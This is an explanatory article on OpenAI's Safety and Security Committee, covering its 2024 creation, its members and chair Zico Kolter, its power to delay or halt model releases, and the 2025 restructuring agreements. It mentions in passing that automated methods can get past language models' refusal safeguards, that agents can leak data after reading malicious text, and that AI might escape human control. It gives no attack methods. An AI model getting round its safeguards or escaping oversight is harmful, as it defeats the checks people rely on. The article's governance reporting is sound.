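# OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: its members, its chair Zico Kolter and its powers

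## Why OpenAI's board set up a safety committee in May 2024

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT. It oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI and, according to Inside Philanthropy, can require the company to fix a model before releasing it or to delay the release. When he became a member, Paul Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that this matters because he sees a real chance that fast-improving AI will escape human control in the near term, and the committee oversees how OpenAI manages that risk.

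The committee could only give advice when the board created it on 28 May 2024, and it gained much more authority later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was one of the four directors who first led it.

### A nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can learn and work as well as people do, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders had decided that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that a nonprofit could not raise that much. They set up a commercial company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple, and the nonprofit would own everything beyond it. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment.

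The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's plans to restructure, quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's later limited liability company, which also put the duty to the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". This arrangement lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation.

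OpenAI also had a rule for conflicts of interest on the board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at any time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. The rule covered financial stakes but did not keep the company's managers off the board that supervised them. In March 2019, three of the eight directors, including Altman, were employees of OpenAI LP.

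A board does much of its work through committees, which are small groups of directors given a particular job, such as checking the accounts or choosing new directors, and whatever authority the board decides the job needs. A board committee sits above management, because the board can hire and dismiss the chief executive. A staff safety team consists of employees who test models or research ways of controlling them, and the executives they work for can overrule them, move them or close the team. The staff know far more about the models than directors do, so a board committee on safety depends on them for most of its information.

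### Altman's dismissal and the new board

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Its stated reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). The directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, who were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to Nover's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*, OpenAI's staff and Microsoft, its lead investor, then pressed the board to take Altman back. He returned within a week, and every director except D'Angelo left the board.

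Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair of the new board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him and D'Angelo. *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* reproduces messages to staff in which Taylor promised a larger board with experience running "from technology to safety to policy", better governance, and an independent committee to oversee a review of Altman's dismissal. Taylor and Summers were the committee's only members, and overseeing the review was its only task. They hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. Taylor and Summers then took the firm's findings to the full board with a recommendation.

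OpenAI released a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and the directors, not to concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required it to remove him. Toner gave her own public account of the reasons in May 2024, and Taylor and Summers rejected it, as Analytics India Magazine reported. By WilmerHale's account, then, the safety committee was not a late response to a dispute about safety in 2023.

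Altman rejoined the board that March along with three new directors, bringing the total to seven. The new directors were Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board also adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline, and it created several committees. OpenAI named only one of these, a Mission & Strategy committee, and did not mention a safety committee at the time.

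### The departures of May 2024

Two months later, in mid-May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had jointly led its superalignment team, which worked to keep AI systems, including those more capable than people, aligned with their makers' intended objectives. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after creating it, and moved some of its members to other groups, according to the Reuters report in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024).

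Leike publicly accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over its core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. His complaint concerned how executives weighed safety research against products. A board can settle that question if it chooses to, but a staff team cannot, because it works for the same executives.

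The board announced its new committee less than two weeks after the team closed. On the same day, Leike said he was joining Anthropic, a rival AI company, to continue the same line of research.

### What the board announced

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May. Four directors would lead it, and five senior employees would also sit on it. OpenAI listed Taylor, who also chaired the full board, as the committee's chair, though some news reports described Altman as its leader. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, joined the committee in June 2024 when he became a director.

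| Member | Position at the time | Place in the company |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair of OpenAI's board | Outside director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Outside director |
| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Outside director |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Director and executive |
| Aleksander Madry | Head of preparedness (testing models for dangerous capabilities) | Employee |
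| Lilian Weng | Head of safety systems | Employee |
| John Schulman | Head of alignment science | Employee |
| Matt Knight | Head of security | Employee |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist, in succession to Sutskever | Employee |
| Paul Nakasone (from June) | Retired general | Outside director |

Directors led the committee, as they would any board committee, but more than half of its first nine members headed the departments whose work it would examine. OpenAI also promised to consult outside experts and named two former government cybersecurity officials, John Carlin and Rob Joyce, who already advised the company on security. After Nakasone joined, the outsiders' experience was mostly in protecting computer systems from attack. Expertise on whether a model might itself behave dangerously came mainly from OpenAI's own staff.

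OpenAI said the committee would advise the full board on critical safety and security decisions across the organisation's work. It did not say the committee could delay a model, set conditions for its release or give orders to management. The committee's first task was to evaluate and further develop the company's processes and safeguards over 90 days, until late August. It would then give its recommendations to the full board. After the directors had considered them, OpenAI would publish an update on the ones they adopted "in a manner that is consistent with safety and security".

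OpenAI promised to report only the recommendations that the board accepted, so the public might not learn about any it rejected. The proviso about safety and security has an obvious justification, since a detailed account of a company's defences can help an attacker, but it also let OpenAI decide how much to reveal.

The full board also provided little independent review, because four of its seven directors sat on the committee, and five of eight did after Nakasone joined. If the committee's members agreed, they had enough votes to adopt their own recommendations, so the board was unlikely to ignore the committee's advice. Altman could help draft that advice and then, as a director, help decide what to do with it.

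### The objection to Altman's seat, and OpenAI's case

On the day of the announcement, Fortune described Leike's criticisms and observed that Altman's oversight of the safety committee "could be scrutinized". Altman was responsible as chief executive for the products that, in Leike's view, had taken priority over safety, and he would now help judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough, alongside five people who worked for him. Under the 2019 voting rule, directors with money at stake had to stand aside from certain decisions, but OpenAI announced no comparable rule for a director whose own management was under review.

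Most of the criticism at the time was about the membership as a whole. Udayavani, an Indian news outlet, carried a report that the committee was "filled with company insiders", and IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) predicted that it would do little to satisfy critics, citing a similar verdict from the technology site TechCrunch. In Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism*, the security consultant John Bambenek said that he saw no outside involvement and that an "echo chamber effect" might lead the group to overlook risks from more advanced models. He overstated the case by saying that the members all seemed to be OpenAI employees or executives, because Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman were neither. But none of those three was an AI safety researcher, so on technical questions they would have had to rely on Altman's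 staff or find advice elsewhere, which is close to what Bambenek feared.

Toner and McCauley, the former directors, argued in *The Economist* that AI companies cannot govern themselves and that governments need to oversee them, Security Boulevard reported. Changing the committee's members could not have met that objection. Ilia Kolochenko, who runs the security firm ImmuniWeb, welcomed the committee but doubted that it would make "a radical improvement", given OpenAI's recent turbulence. He also thought that a focus on safety left out other harms, above all the collection of people's data from the internet without permission.

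Unlike the sceptics, Stephen Kowski, an executive at the email-security company SlashNext, thought the committee was a sensible follow-up to the safety commitments that OpenAI and other firms had made at a summit in South Korea the week before. He said governments were paying such close attention that AI companies had little choice but to set up this kind of oversight. A commentator quoted by Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, saw the committee as a sign that OpenAI was completing its shift to a commercial entity.

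OpenAI justified the committee by pointing to the progress of its models. It had recently begun training its next frontier model, its term for the most advanced systems, and expected the result to bring it "to the next level of capabilities" on the way to AGI. It said it was proud of models that led the industry "on both capabilities and safety" and welcomed "a robust debate at this important moment". OpenAI gave a similar reason four months later in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), saying it had set up the committee to advise on critical decisions as its models reached each new level of capability.

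OpenAI did not mention Sutskever, Leike or the superalignment team in either statement. The claim that the departures prompted the committee is an inference from the timing, but it is reasonable and compatible with the company's explanation. The board expected much more capable models and had just lost the leaders of the team preparing for them, and both were grounds to act.

The company's explanation supports closer attention to safety by directors, but it doesn't explain why the chief executive, Sam Altman, needed to be on the committee, and OpenAI gave no reason for that in the announcement. Altman knows the business and could see that recommendations took effect, but the committee could have had those benefits by calling him to its meetings. In September 2024, after the 90-day review, the board reconstituted the committee without Altman or the five employees.

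## Zico Kolter becomes chair and the committee gains power to delay releases, September 2024

On 16 September 2024 OpenAI published the recommendations from the committee's 90-day review and said it was adopting them. The first was to put safety and security under independent governance. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board five weeks earlier, would chair a smaller committee with Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. TIME reported that Altman, Bret Taylor and all the OpenAI employees had left the committee. OpenAI's announcement did not mention the departures.

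Altman was on the committee that made this recommendation, so he had in effect helped propose his own removal. OpenAI did not explain why it had changed its mind. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, thought the company wanted to address concerns about conflicts of interest.

### The power to delay a release

Until then, the committee had only advised. OpenAI wrote that the committee would now, "along with the full board", oversee model launches, with the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. OpenAI's leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for every major model release. The committee would also receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on what OpenAI's monitoring found after a release.

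The phrase about the full board leaves it unclear whether the committee and the board could each delay a release or had to act together. If they had to act together, the committee was in a weaker position than before. Its directors had made up a majority of the board over the summer, but the four new members were a minority of nine, and Altman was still one of the other five.

In February 2025, before an international AI summit in Paris, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) described the committee as having "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". This time OpenAI did not mention the full board, which suggests that the committee could act alone, but the description was a one-sentence summary in a progress report. OpenAI has not published the board's written consent of September 2024, the resolution that defines the committee's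 authority.

A power to delay is also weaker than a power to approve. Without an approval requirement, a release goes ahead unless the committee's members learn of a problem in time and decide to step in.

OpenAI said the committee had already reviewed the safety evaluation results for o1 and the criteria the company had used to decide whether the model was fit to launch. OpenAI had just released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It did not disclose what the committee concluded or whether it asked for changes. The announcement described the new committee as yet to be formed, so the members who reviewed o1 probably included Altman.

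### The other recommendations

OpenAI planned to restrict employees' access to internal information more tightly, hire more people for its round-the-clock security teams and keep investing in the security of its research and products. It was also considering a centre for AI companies to share information about threats. It promised to look for more ways to explain its safety work, and pointed to the system cards it already published, which report a model's abilities, risks and test results. It would also seek more testing by outside organisations, and cited recent agreements with the US and British governments' AI safety institutes.

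Most of these were plans to explore something or continue existing work, so it would be hard to show later that OpenAI had failed to carry them out. The last recommendation was more definite. OpenAI would create a single safety and security framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches", and the committee would approve it. OpenAI did not say whether the board had rejected any other recommendations.

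### What "independent" meant

None of the new committee's members worked for OpenAI, so it was independent of the company's management. This addressed the main objection to the original membership, that Altman and five of his staff were helping to judge their own work.

Taylor was an outside director, so the rule against executives does not explain why he left. He also runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, but a business tie like that cannot have disqualified him, because D'Angelo had one too and stayed. After Taylor's departure, the committee and the full board no longer had the same leader.

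The committee was not independent of OpenAI's board, because all four members were directors. The heise online article *OpenAI founds independent body* said this made it unclear how the committee was supposed to be independent. The board also appointed the chief executive and supervised the business. According to TIME, OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation that could reach $150 billion, and the deal might depend on a change to its corporate structure. The four directors would share responsibility for deciding on that change while also deciding whether a valuable product was safe to sell.

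The committee still relied on OpenAI's staff for information. OpenAI promised regular contact with its safety and security teams, which would let members hear from people below the top executives. But it did not mention any staff or advisers who would answer only to the committee.

### Zico Kolter

Kolter was the only AI researcher of the four. He began studying AI as a first-year student at Georgetown University in the early 2000s, when machine learning was "an esoteric, niche area", he told O'Brien (2025) in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*. He completed a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 2010, spent two years at MIT and then moved to Carnegie Mellon. He knew OpenAI's founders well enough to attend its launch party in 2015. When he joined the board on 8 August 2024, he had been at Carnegie Mellon for 12 years and had recently become head of its machine learning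 department.

Much of Kolter's research is about robustness, an AI system's ability to keep working correctly when someone alters its input to make it fail. An image classifier, for example, may label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy with changes too small for a person to notice. Ordinary tests can find such failures but cannot prove that none remain. OpenAI (2024) credited Kolter with the first methods for building deep learning models with guaranteed robustness, meaning a mathematical proof that no alteration up to a certain size will change the model's answer. He also found ways to build fixed constraints into neural networks.

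In 2023 his team turned to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and the team showed that an automated process could get past those safeguards. If a company argues that a model is safe to release because it refuses to help with an attack, Kolter's results give the committee a reason to ask how well the refusals hold up against someone determined to defeat them. In August 2024 he said that bigger systems would need "more and more automated ways to assess their safety", according to The Bradford Era's *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety* (2024).

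OpenAI described Kolter's field as AI safety, alignment and robustness. The projects it listed were mostly about robustness and attacks on safeguards, and none dealt with whether a very capable model might pursue aims its developers did not intend. Sutskever and Leike's disbanded team had worked on that problem, but no one on the new committee specialised in it until Paul Christiano joined in 2026.

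Kolter was once chief data scientist at the software company C3.ai. When he joined OpenAI's board, he was chief expert at the engineering company Bosch and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI security company he co-founded. Gray Swan now lists him as chief scientist. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* describes its business as attacking AI systems to test them, and protecting them once they are in use. The company's customers include ordinary businesses and the laboratories that build the most advanced models. When it announced that it had raised $40 million, Gray Swan described itself as trusted by "every major frontier lab".

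That phrase presumably includes OpenAI. If OpenAI pays for Gray Swan's services, Kolter oversees the safety work of a customer of his own company. He would have a financial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI's managers, and perhaps to favour more testing of the kind Gray Swan sells. There appears to be no public statement on whether he recuses himself when a decision might affect Gray Swan. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

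### D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman

D'Angelo was an early chief technology officer of Facebook, co-founded Quora and has been on OpenAI's board since 2018. He had served on the board far longer than the committee's other members, and was the only one of them who had taken part in dismissing Altman in 2023. That vote is some evidence that he was willing to oppose the chief executive.

D'Angelo also has the clearest business tie to OpenAI. Quora runs Poe, a service that gives users access to chatbots from several companies, and Not For Private Gain calls it a major OpenAI customer. Poe also competes with ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in 2026 that after Quora launched its chatbot in February 2023, he had supported removing D'Angelo from the board, or at least having him stand aside from some decisions. WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* reports that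 D'Angelo did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Delaying a model could hurt Quora as a customer or help it as a competitor, so it is hard to say how the tie would affect his decisions.

Nakasone spent his career in the US Army, much of it in cyber operations. He helped create US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's operations in computer networks, and led it for longer than anyone else. After retiring, he became founding director of Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Defense. This experience made him well qualified to judge OpenAI's security. When he joined the board, OpenAI (2024) said it needed to protect its supercomputers, its customers' data and its model weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A thief who stole the weights could run a copy of the model.

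Seligman, a lawyer, clerked for Justice Thurgood Marshall at the US Supreme Court and was later a partner at the law firm Williams & Connolly, where her clients included Bill and Hillary Clinton. At Sony she was general counsel, responsible for legal compliance worldwide, and president of Sony Entertainment. When she became a director in March 2024, she also sat on the boards of three public companies: Paramount Global, the gene-therapy company MeiraGTx and the space company Intuitive Machines (OpenAI, 2024). She had long experience of making managers follow rules, but not of working with AI.

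In September 2026 the campaign Not For Private Gain, a persistent critic of OpenAI, counted six of the company's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The six included D'Angelo but not Kolter, Nakasone or Seligman. As a critic, the campaign had a strong reason to list any ties it found. But it did not count Kolter's position at Gray Swan, which does business in the same market, so its list may be incomplete.

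### How a release reaches the committee

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. It first published the policy in December 2023 and replaced it with a second version on 15 April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

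For each, OpenAI set two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it would make existing dangers significantly worse, for instance by giving a person with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place even while it is still developing the model. Suppose that OpenAI has built a new model that may have reached the High threshold in biology. Its release would go through these steps:

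1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, so that they can estimate how much help a determined attacker might get from it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an evaluation by an outside organisation.
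3. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. They set out how the harm could happen, which safeguards would prevent it, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains.
4. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
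5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. He can accept the remaining risk, and he can reject the group's advice.
6. The Safety and Security Committee can review that decision.

Chief executive Sam Altman has a great deal of control over the internal stages. OpenAI's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The committee is therefore the first body in the process that Altman does not appoint or manage.

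OpenAI describes the committee's role in two sentences of an appendix to the framework. The committee "can review decisions and otherwise require reports and information from OpenAI Leadership" as needed for the board's oversight. The board "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". OpenAI does not mention the committee's authority to delay a release, which it had told governments about two months earlier. The committee may have kept that power under the unpublished resolution, but someone who read only the framework would conclude that the committee could investigate a release and that only the full board could stop one.

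The procedure does not require OpenAI to wait for the committee before a release. OpenAI sets no deadline for a review and does not say whether it should happen before or after launch. The briefings promised in September 2024 should give members a chance to object in time, but they cover only "major" releases, a term that OpenAI did not define. The framework applies more widely, including to some AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally and some changes to models it has already released.

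The second version also left more to judgement. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI retested a model with its safeguards in place and could release it only if its risk score was "medium" or lower. OpenAI later decided that this method was flawed, because testing a safeguarded model's abilities is a poor way to measure how well each safeguard works. It now asks the Safety Advisory Group to weigh all the evidence and decide whether the risk is small enough. That may well be the better method, but a score is easier to check than a judgement, so the committee would need more information to challenge management's conclusion.

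It is also unclear whether the committee approved the new version of the Preparedness Framework. In September 2024 OpenAI promised that the committee would approve its single framework for launches, but it never said whether it meant the Preparedness Framework. Changes to that framework go through the same process as a release, in which the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and leadership decides. OpenAI did not mention the committee's approval in the framework or in the post that introduced it, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

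OpenAI promises to publish its test results for major releases and its reasons for going ahead, though it may shorten or redact them. Employees can ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Neither promise covers the committee, which can question a release, or let it pass without a review, and leave no public record of either.

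## What the October 2025 restructuring agreements gave the committee

The October 2025 restructuring gave OpenAI's business, now called OpenAI Group PBC, its own board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI met certain conditions. These required, among other things, that the Safety and Security Committee stay in the nonprofit and have a right to approve the company's actions on safety and security and the power to halt a release. Until then, the committee had held its powers at the discretion of OpenAI's board.

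### Why two attorneys general could set conditions

OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California. A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors if they neglect its purpose, so state attorneys general do most of the enforcement. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity exists to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere.

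While the charity controlled the business, this authority covered the business too. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control. Under its plan (OpenAI, 2024), a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said that investors wanted ordinary shares before they would provide money on the scale it needed. The plan did not mention the committee. The lawyer Tyler Whitmer campaigned against it with Not For Private Gain. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview recorded in November 2025, he said the nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder and the attorneys general would have lost most of their influence over the company as a result.

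Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review in October 2024. In May 2025, after talks with her and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Not For Private Gain replied that unless the company's charter imposed a primary duty to the mission, its directors would still not have one. In September, Taylor (2025) promised in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* a charter under which the mission would always guide safety decisions.

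OpenAI reached its agreement with California on 27 October. Jennings issued Delaware's Statement of No Objection the next day, and the restructuring took effect.

### The California memorandum

Clause 8 of OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's board to decide safety and security issues by the mission alone, without weighing shareholders' financial interests or anything else. The same rule covers everything the committee's members do in that role. OpenAI had to write this rule into the company's charter because directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance shareholders' interests against the public purpose, as the company's directors still do on other matters. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) gives lobbying as an example of a subject that the rule does not explicitly cover.

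A duty to the mission does not always require caution. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, so a director could favour a quick release because the model would help people, or because a less careful competitor might otherwise take the lead. Avoiding lost sales would not be a proper reason. The clause applies to directors and does not mention the executives who make release decisions before the committee reviews them.

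Under Clause 9, the committee stays in the nonprofit and is to have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. This required a contract between the nonprofit and the company, because the company now had its own board and one corporation's committee cannot ordinarily give orders to another corporation. OpenAI had to send California the contract and any material amendments, but did not have to publish them.

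The strength of the right depends on that contract and on the board's unpublished resolution of September 2024. The one phrase from the resolution that appears in the memorandum gives the committee the job of "overseeing and reviewing" safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to release the resolution and the relevant terms of the contract.

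A right of approval normally means that nothing happens until the holder agrees, which would be stronger than the power to delay that OpenAI announced in 2024. But the word "effective" might mean only that the committee gets a real chance to object. The right must also be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and OpenAI has not described that practice in detail. The contract preserved a strong check if the committee had been signing off on every major release, but it may have preserved something much weaker if the committee had mostly received briefings.

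Clause 10 named Kolter as the committee's chair and requires the chair to be a director of the nonprofit but not of the company. He may observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about AI safety and security. This makes it harder for executives to tell the board about a problem without Kolter finding out, but it does not help if they never tell the board. The ban on company directors applies only to the chair, and the other three members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, all joined the company's board.

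Clause 11 lets the committee require measures to reduce a risk, up to and including stopping a release. This applies even when a model is below the risk thresholds at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would hold it back. The framework tracks only three kinds of dangerous ability, so the committee can block a model's release over some other danger even if the model passes every test in the framework. The clause does not expressly allow the committee to stop a training run or the use of a model inside OpenAI, although its oversight extends to development.

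Under clause 13, the company must give the nonprofit the services it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, including access to research, models and employees. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Clause 9 has no equivalent rule for disputes over what counts as "safety and security". Clause 13 also doesn't entitle the committee to any staff of its own. The committee could ask for company employees to help it, but they would presumably still work for the company whose decisions they were checking.

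Clause 14 required a second director, besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board within one year. The text refers to a "current" director, so OpenAI could meet the condition by moving someone off the company's board rather than recruiting. OpenAI's *Our structure* described the change as a transition of this kind. The second director does not have to join the committee or know anything about AI safety.

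### Notice and enforcement

The nonprofit must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no notice period and does not require California's consent. By contrast, the nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company, a change to the company's mission or a material cut in its own special voting rights. California can hire experts to review those transactions at the nonprofit's expense.

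Senior people from the company must be available to meet California's officials every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The Safety and Security Committee has no such requirement. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, but the report need not cover the committee's work.

The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes under the memorandum, and neither party can end it without the other's written consent. Users and employees are not parties to it. Whitmer thought the company's charter might also allow a group of shareholders with at least 2% of the shares to sue the directors for putting profit ahead of safety.

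Delaware imposed most of the same conditions, but through a statement by its attorney general rather than an agreement signed by both sides. The Delaware Department of Justice wrote in its press release that the committee "will have" the power to halt releases, while California's version presents this as an existing power that the committee "has and will continue to have". The department also called the committee "a critical decision maker". Its press release does not mention the approval right, though Not For Private Gain locates it in paragraph 7 of the statement itself. Delaware also asked for notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", a broader phrase than California's.

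### What changed from September 2024

| Subject | Before October 2025 | Under the agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a release | OpenAI said the committee, "along with the full board", could delay one | The committee has the power, with no mention of the full board |
| Approving company actions | OpenAI promised that the committee would approve its safety framework | The committee has an "effective approval right" over safety and security actions |
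| Duty to the mission | It came before profit in all the company's decisions | It excludes profit from safety and security decisions only |
| The chair | Sat on the board that controlled the whole business | Sits only on the nonprofit's board and observes the company's |
| Role of the states | General supervision of the charity | The same supervision, plus specific conditions they can enforce |

Some of these changes made up for power the nonprofit's board lost in the restructuring. Previously, the board ran the business and could give it orders on any subject. Afterwards, it could appoint and remove the company's directors and veto a few major corporate changes, but its direct say over the company's work was mostly limited to safety and security. The ban on the chair joining the company's board was new, but the company had no separate board before the restructuring.

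A clearer gain was that the agreements made the committee's powers enforceable. In 2024, OpenAI had described those powers in blog posts and policies that it could revise. If OpenAI now took away the committee's power to halt a release, it would break a written agreement with California and a condition of Delaware's approval.

### A disputed release

Suppose OpenAI has built a new chatbot that falls below every threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Altman wants to release it before a competitor's product comes out. The committee has seen tests suggesting that the chatbot encourages delusions in some people with mental illness, and wants a fix that will take two months.

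The decision belongs to the committee under Clause 11, and the memorandum gives the company no right of appeal. The committee's members cannot consider the competitor's sales. They can consider whether two months without the chatbot would deprive people of something valuable, since that is relevant to the mission. Management might argue that the chatbot's manner is a question of product quality, not safety. The memorandum does not settle that question, though the unpublished contract may.

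The members might also disagree, and the memorandum contains no voting rule. If the committee decides by majority, as board committees usually do, Kolter can stop the release only with the support of members who also sit on the company's board.

If the company released the chatbot anyway, it would probably break its contract with the nonprofit. The nonprofit could sue or replace the company's directors, but only if its own board chose to, and every member of that board except Kolter was also a company director when the restructuring took effect. The board might side with management and put different people on the committee. California's notice clause does not clearly cover such a change. The attorneys general could go to court themselves. In Not For Private Gain's reading, they could also intervene if the committee gave way for commercial reasons.

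State officials would first have to find out about a disagreement of this kind. OpenAI does not have to report it to either state, although officials could ask about it at a quarterly meeting. The public might notice a late launch if OpenAI had announced a date, but otherwise might learn nothing.

### Assessments by the states, OpenAI and Kolter

Jennings and Bonta were both assessing terms they had negotiated. Jennings said the negotiation had been long and intensive and had produced a structure "that requires primacy for safety and security". CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reported that Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI".

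Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, claimed that OpenAI had "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". He said OpenAI was better for the changes it made after talking to the attorneys general, but he did not mention the committee.

Kolter made a more modest claim in an interview published on 2 November 2025, telling O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. He said it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". The memorandum uses the stronger word "require", though Kolter may have been speaking loosely. He would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

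He also took a broad view of the committee's subject. His examples included AI agents that leak data after reading malicious text, the security of model weights, help with designing biological weapons, and chatbots' effects on mental health. The Preparedness Framework does not track some of these risks, so the committee's power to act regardless of the framework's thresholds matters if the committee shares its chair's view.

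### The main objections

Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan and the approval right the most important change. It still concluded that the restructuring "plainly does not advance" OpenAI's charitable mission. Whitmer, who signed the statement, told 80,000 Hours that it was harder to call the result a great deal compared with the old structure, and that it was a bad deal compared with what OpenAI should have been.

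The campaign worried that the committee's powers were either under-defined or defined in documents outsiders couldn't read. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Whitmer, pointed out that vagueness might help the committee, because if its members can decide for themselves what safety and security mean, there is "almost no limit" to the constraints they could put on releases. Their power to do so depends on the contract giving them the last word and on managers bringing them the borderline cases.

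The overlap between the two boards drew more criticism. The nonprofit's directors are supposed to supervise the company's directors, yet all but one of them sat on both boards. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who also signed the statement, told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that this greatly weakened the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the company's board. OpenAI said the overlap was meant "to avoid fragmented governance", and a shared board does at least know what the company is doing. Todor Markov, another former employee, argued that the nonprofit's directors still have a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training on their duties, though the company's compliance chief helps provide it.

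Clause 8 reduces the conflict further, because directors on either board must put the mission first when deciding a safety question. The conflict still arises when they must decide whether something is a safety question. They may also find it hard to ignore a product's commercial importance soon after discussing it at a company board meeting.

The committee's lack of time and staff is a more practical problem. Not For Private Gain said it was unrealistic to expect part-time directors to oversee a company with thousands of employees, and called for full-time staff and outside experts to support them. Clause 13 lets the nonprofit ask for help, so OpenAI could fix this without changing the agreements. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, had little reason to flatter OpenAI, which had subpoenaed him in its legal fight with Elon Musk. He told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic"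 about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

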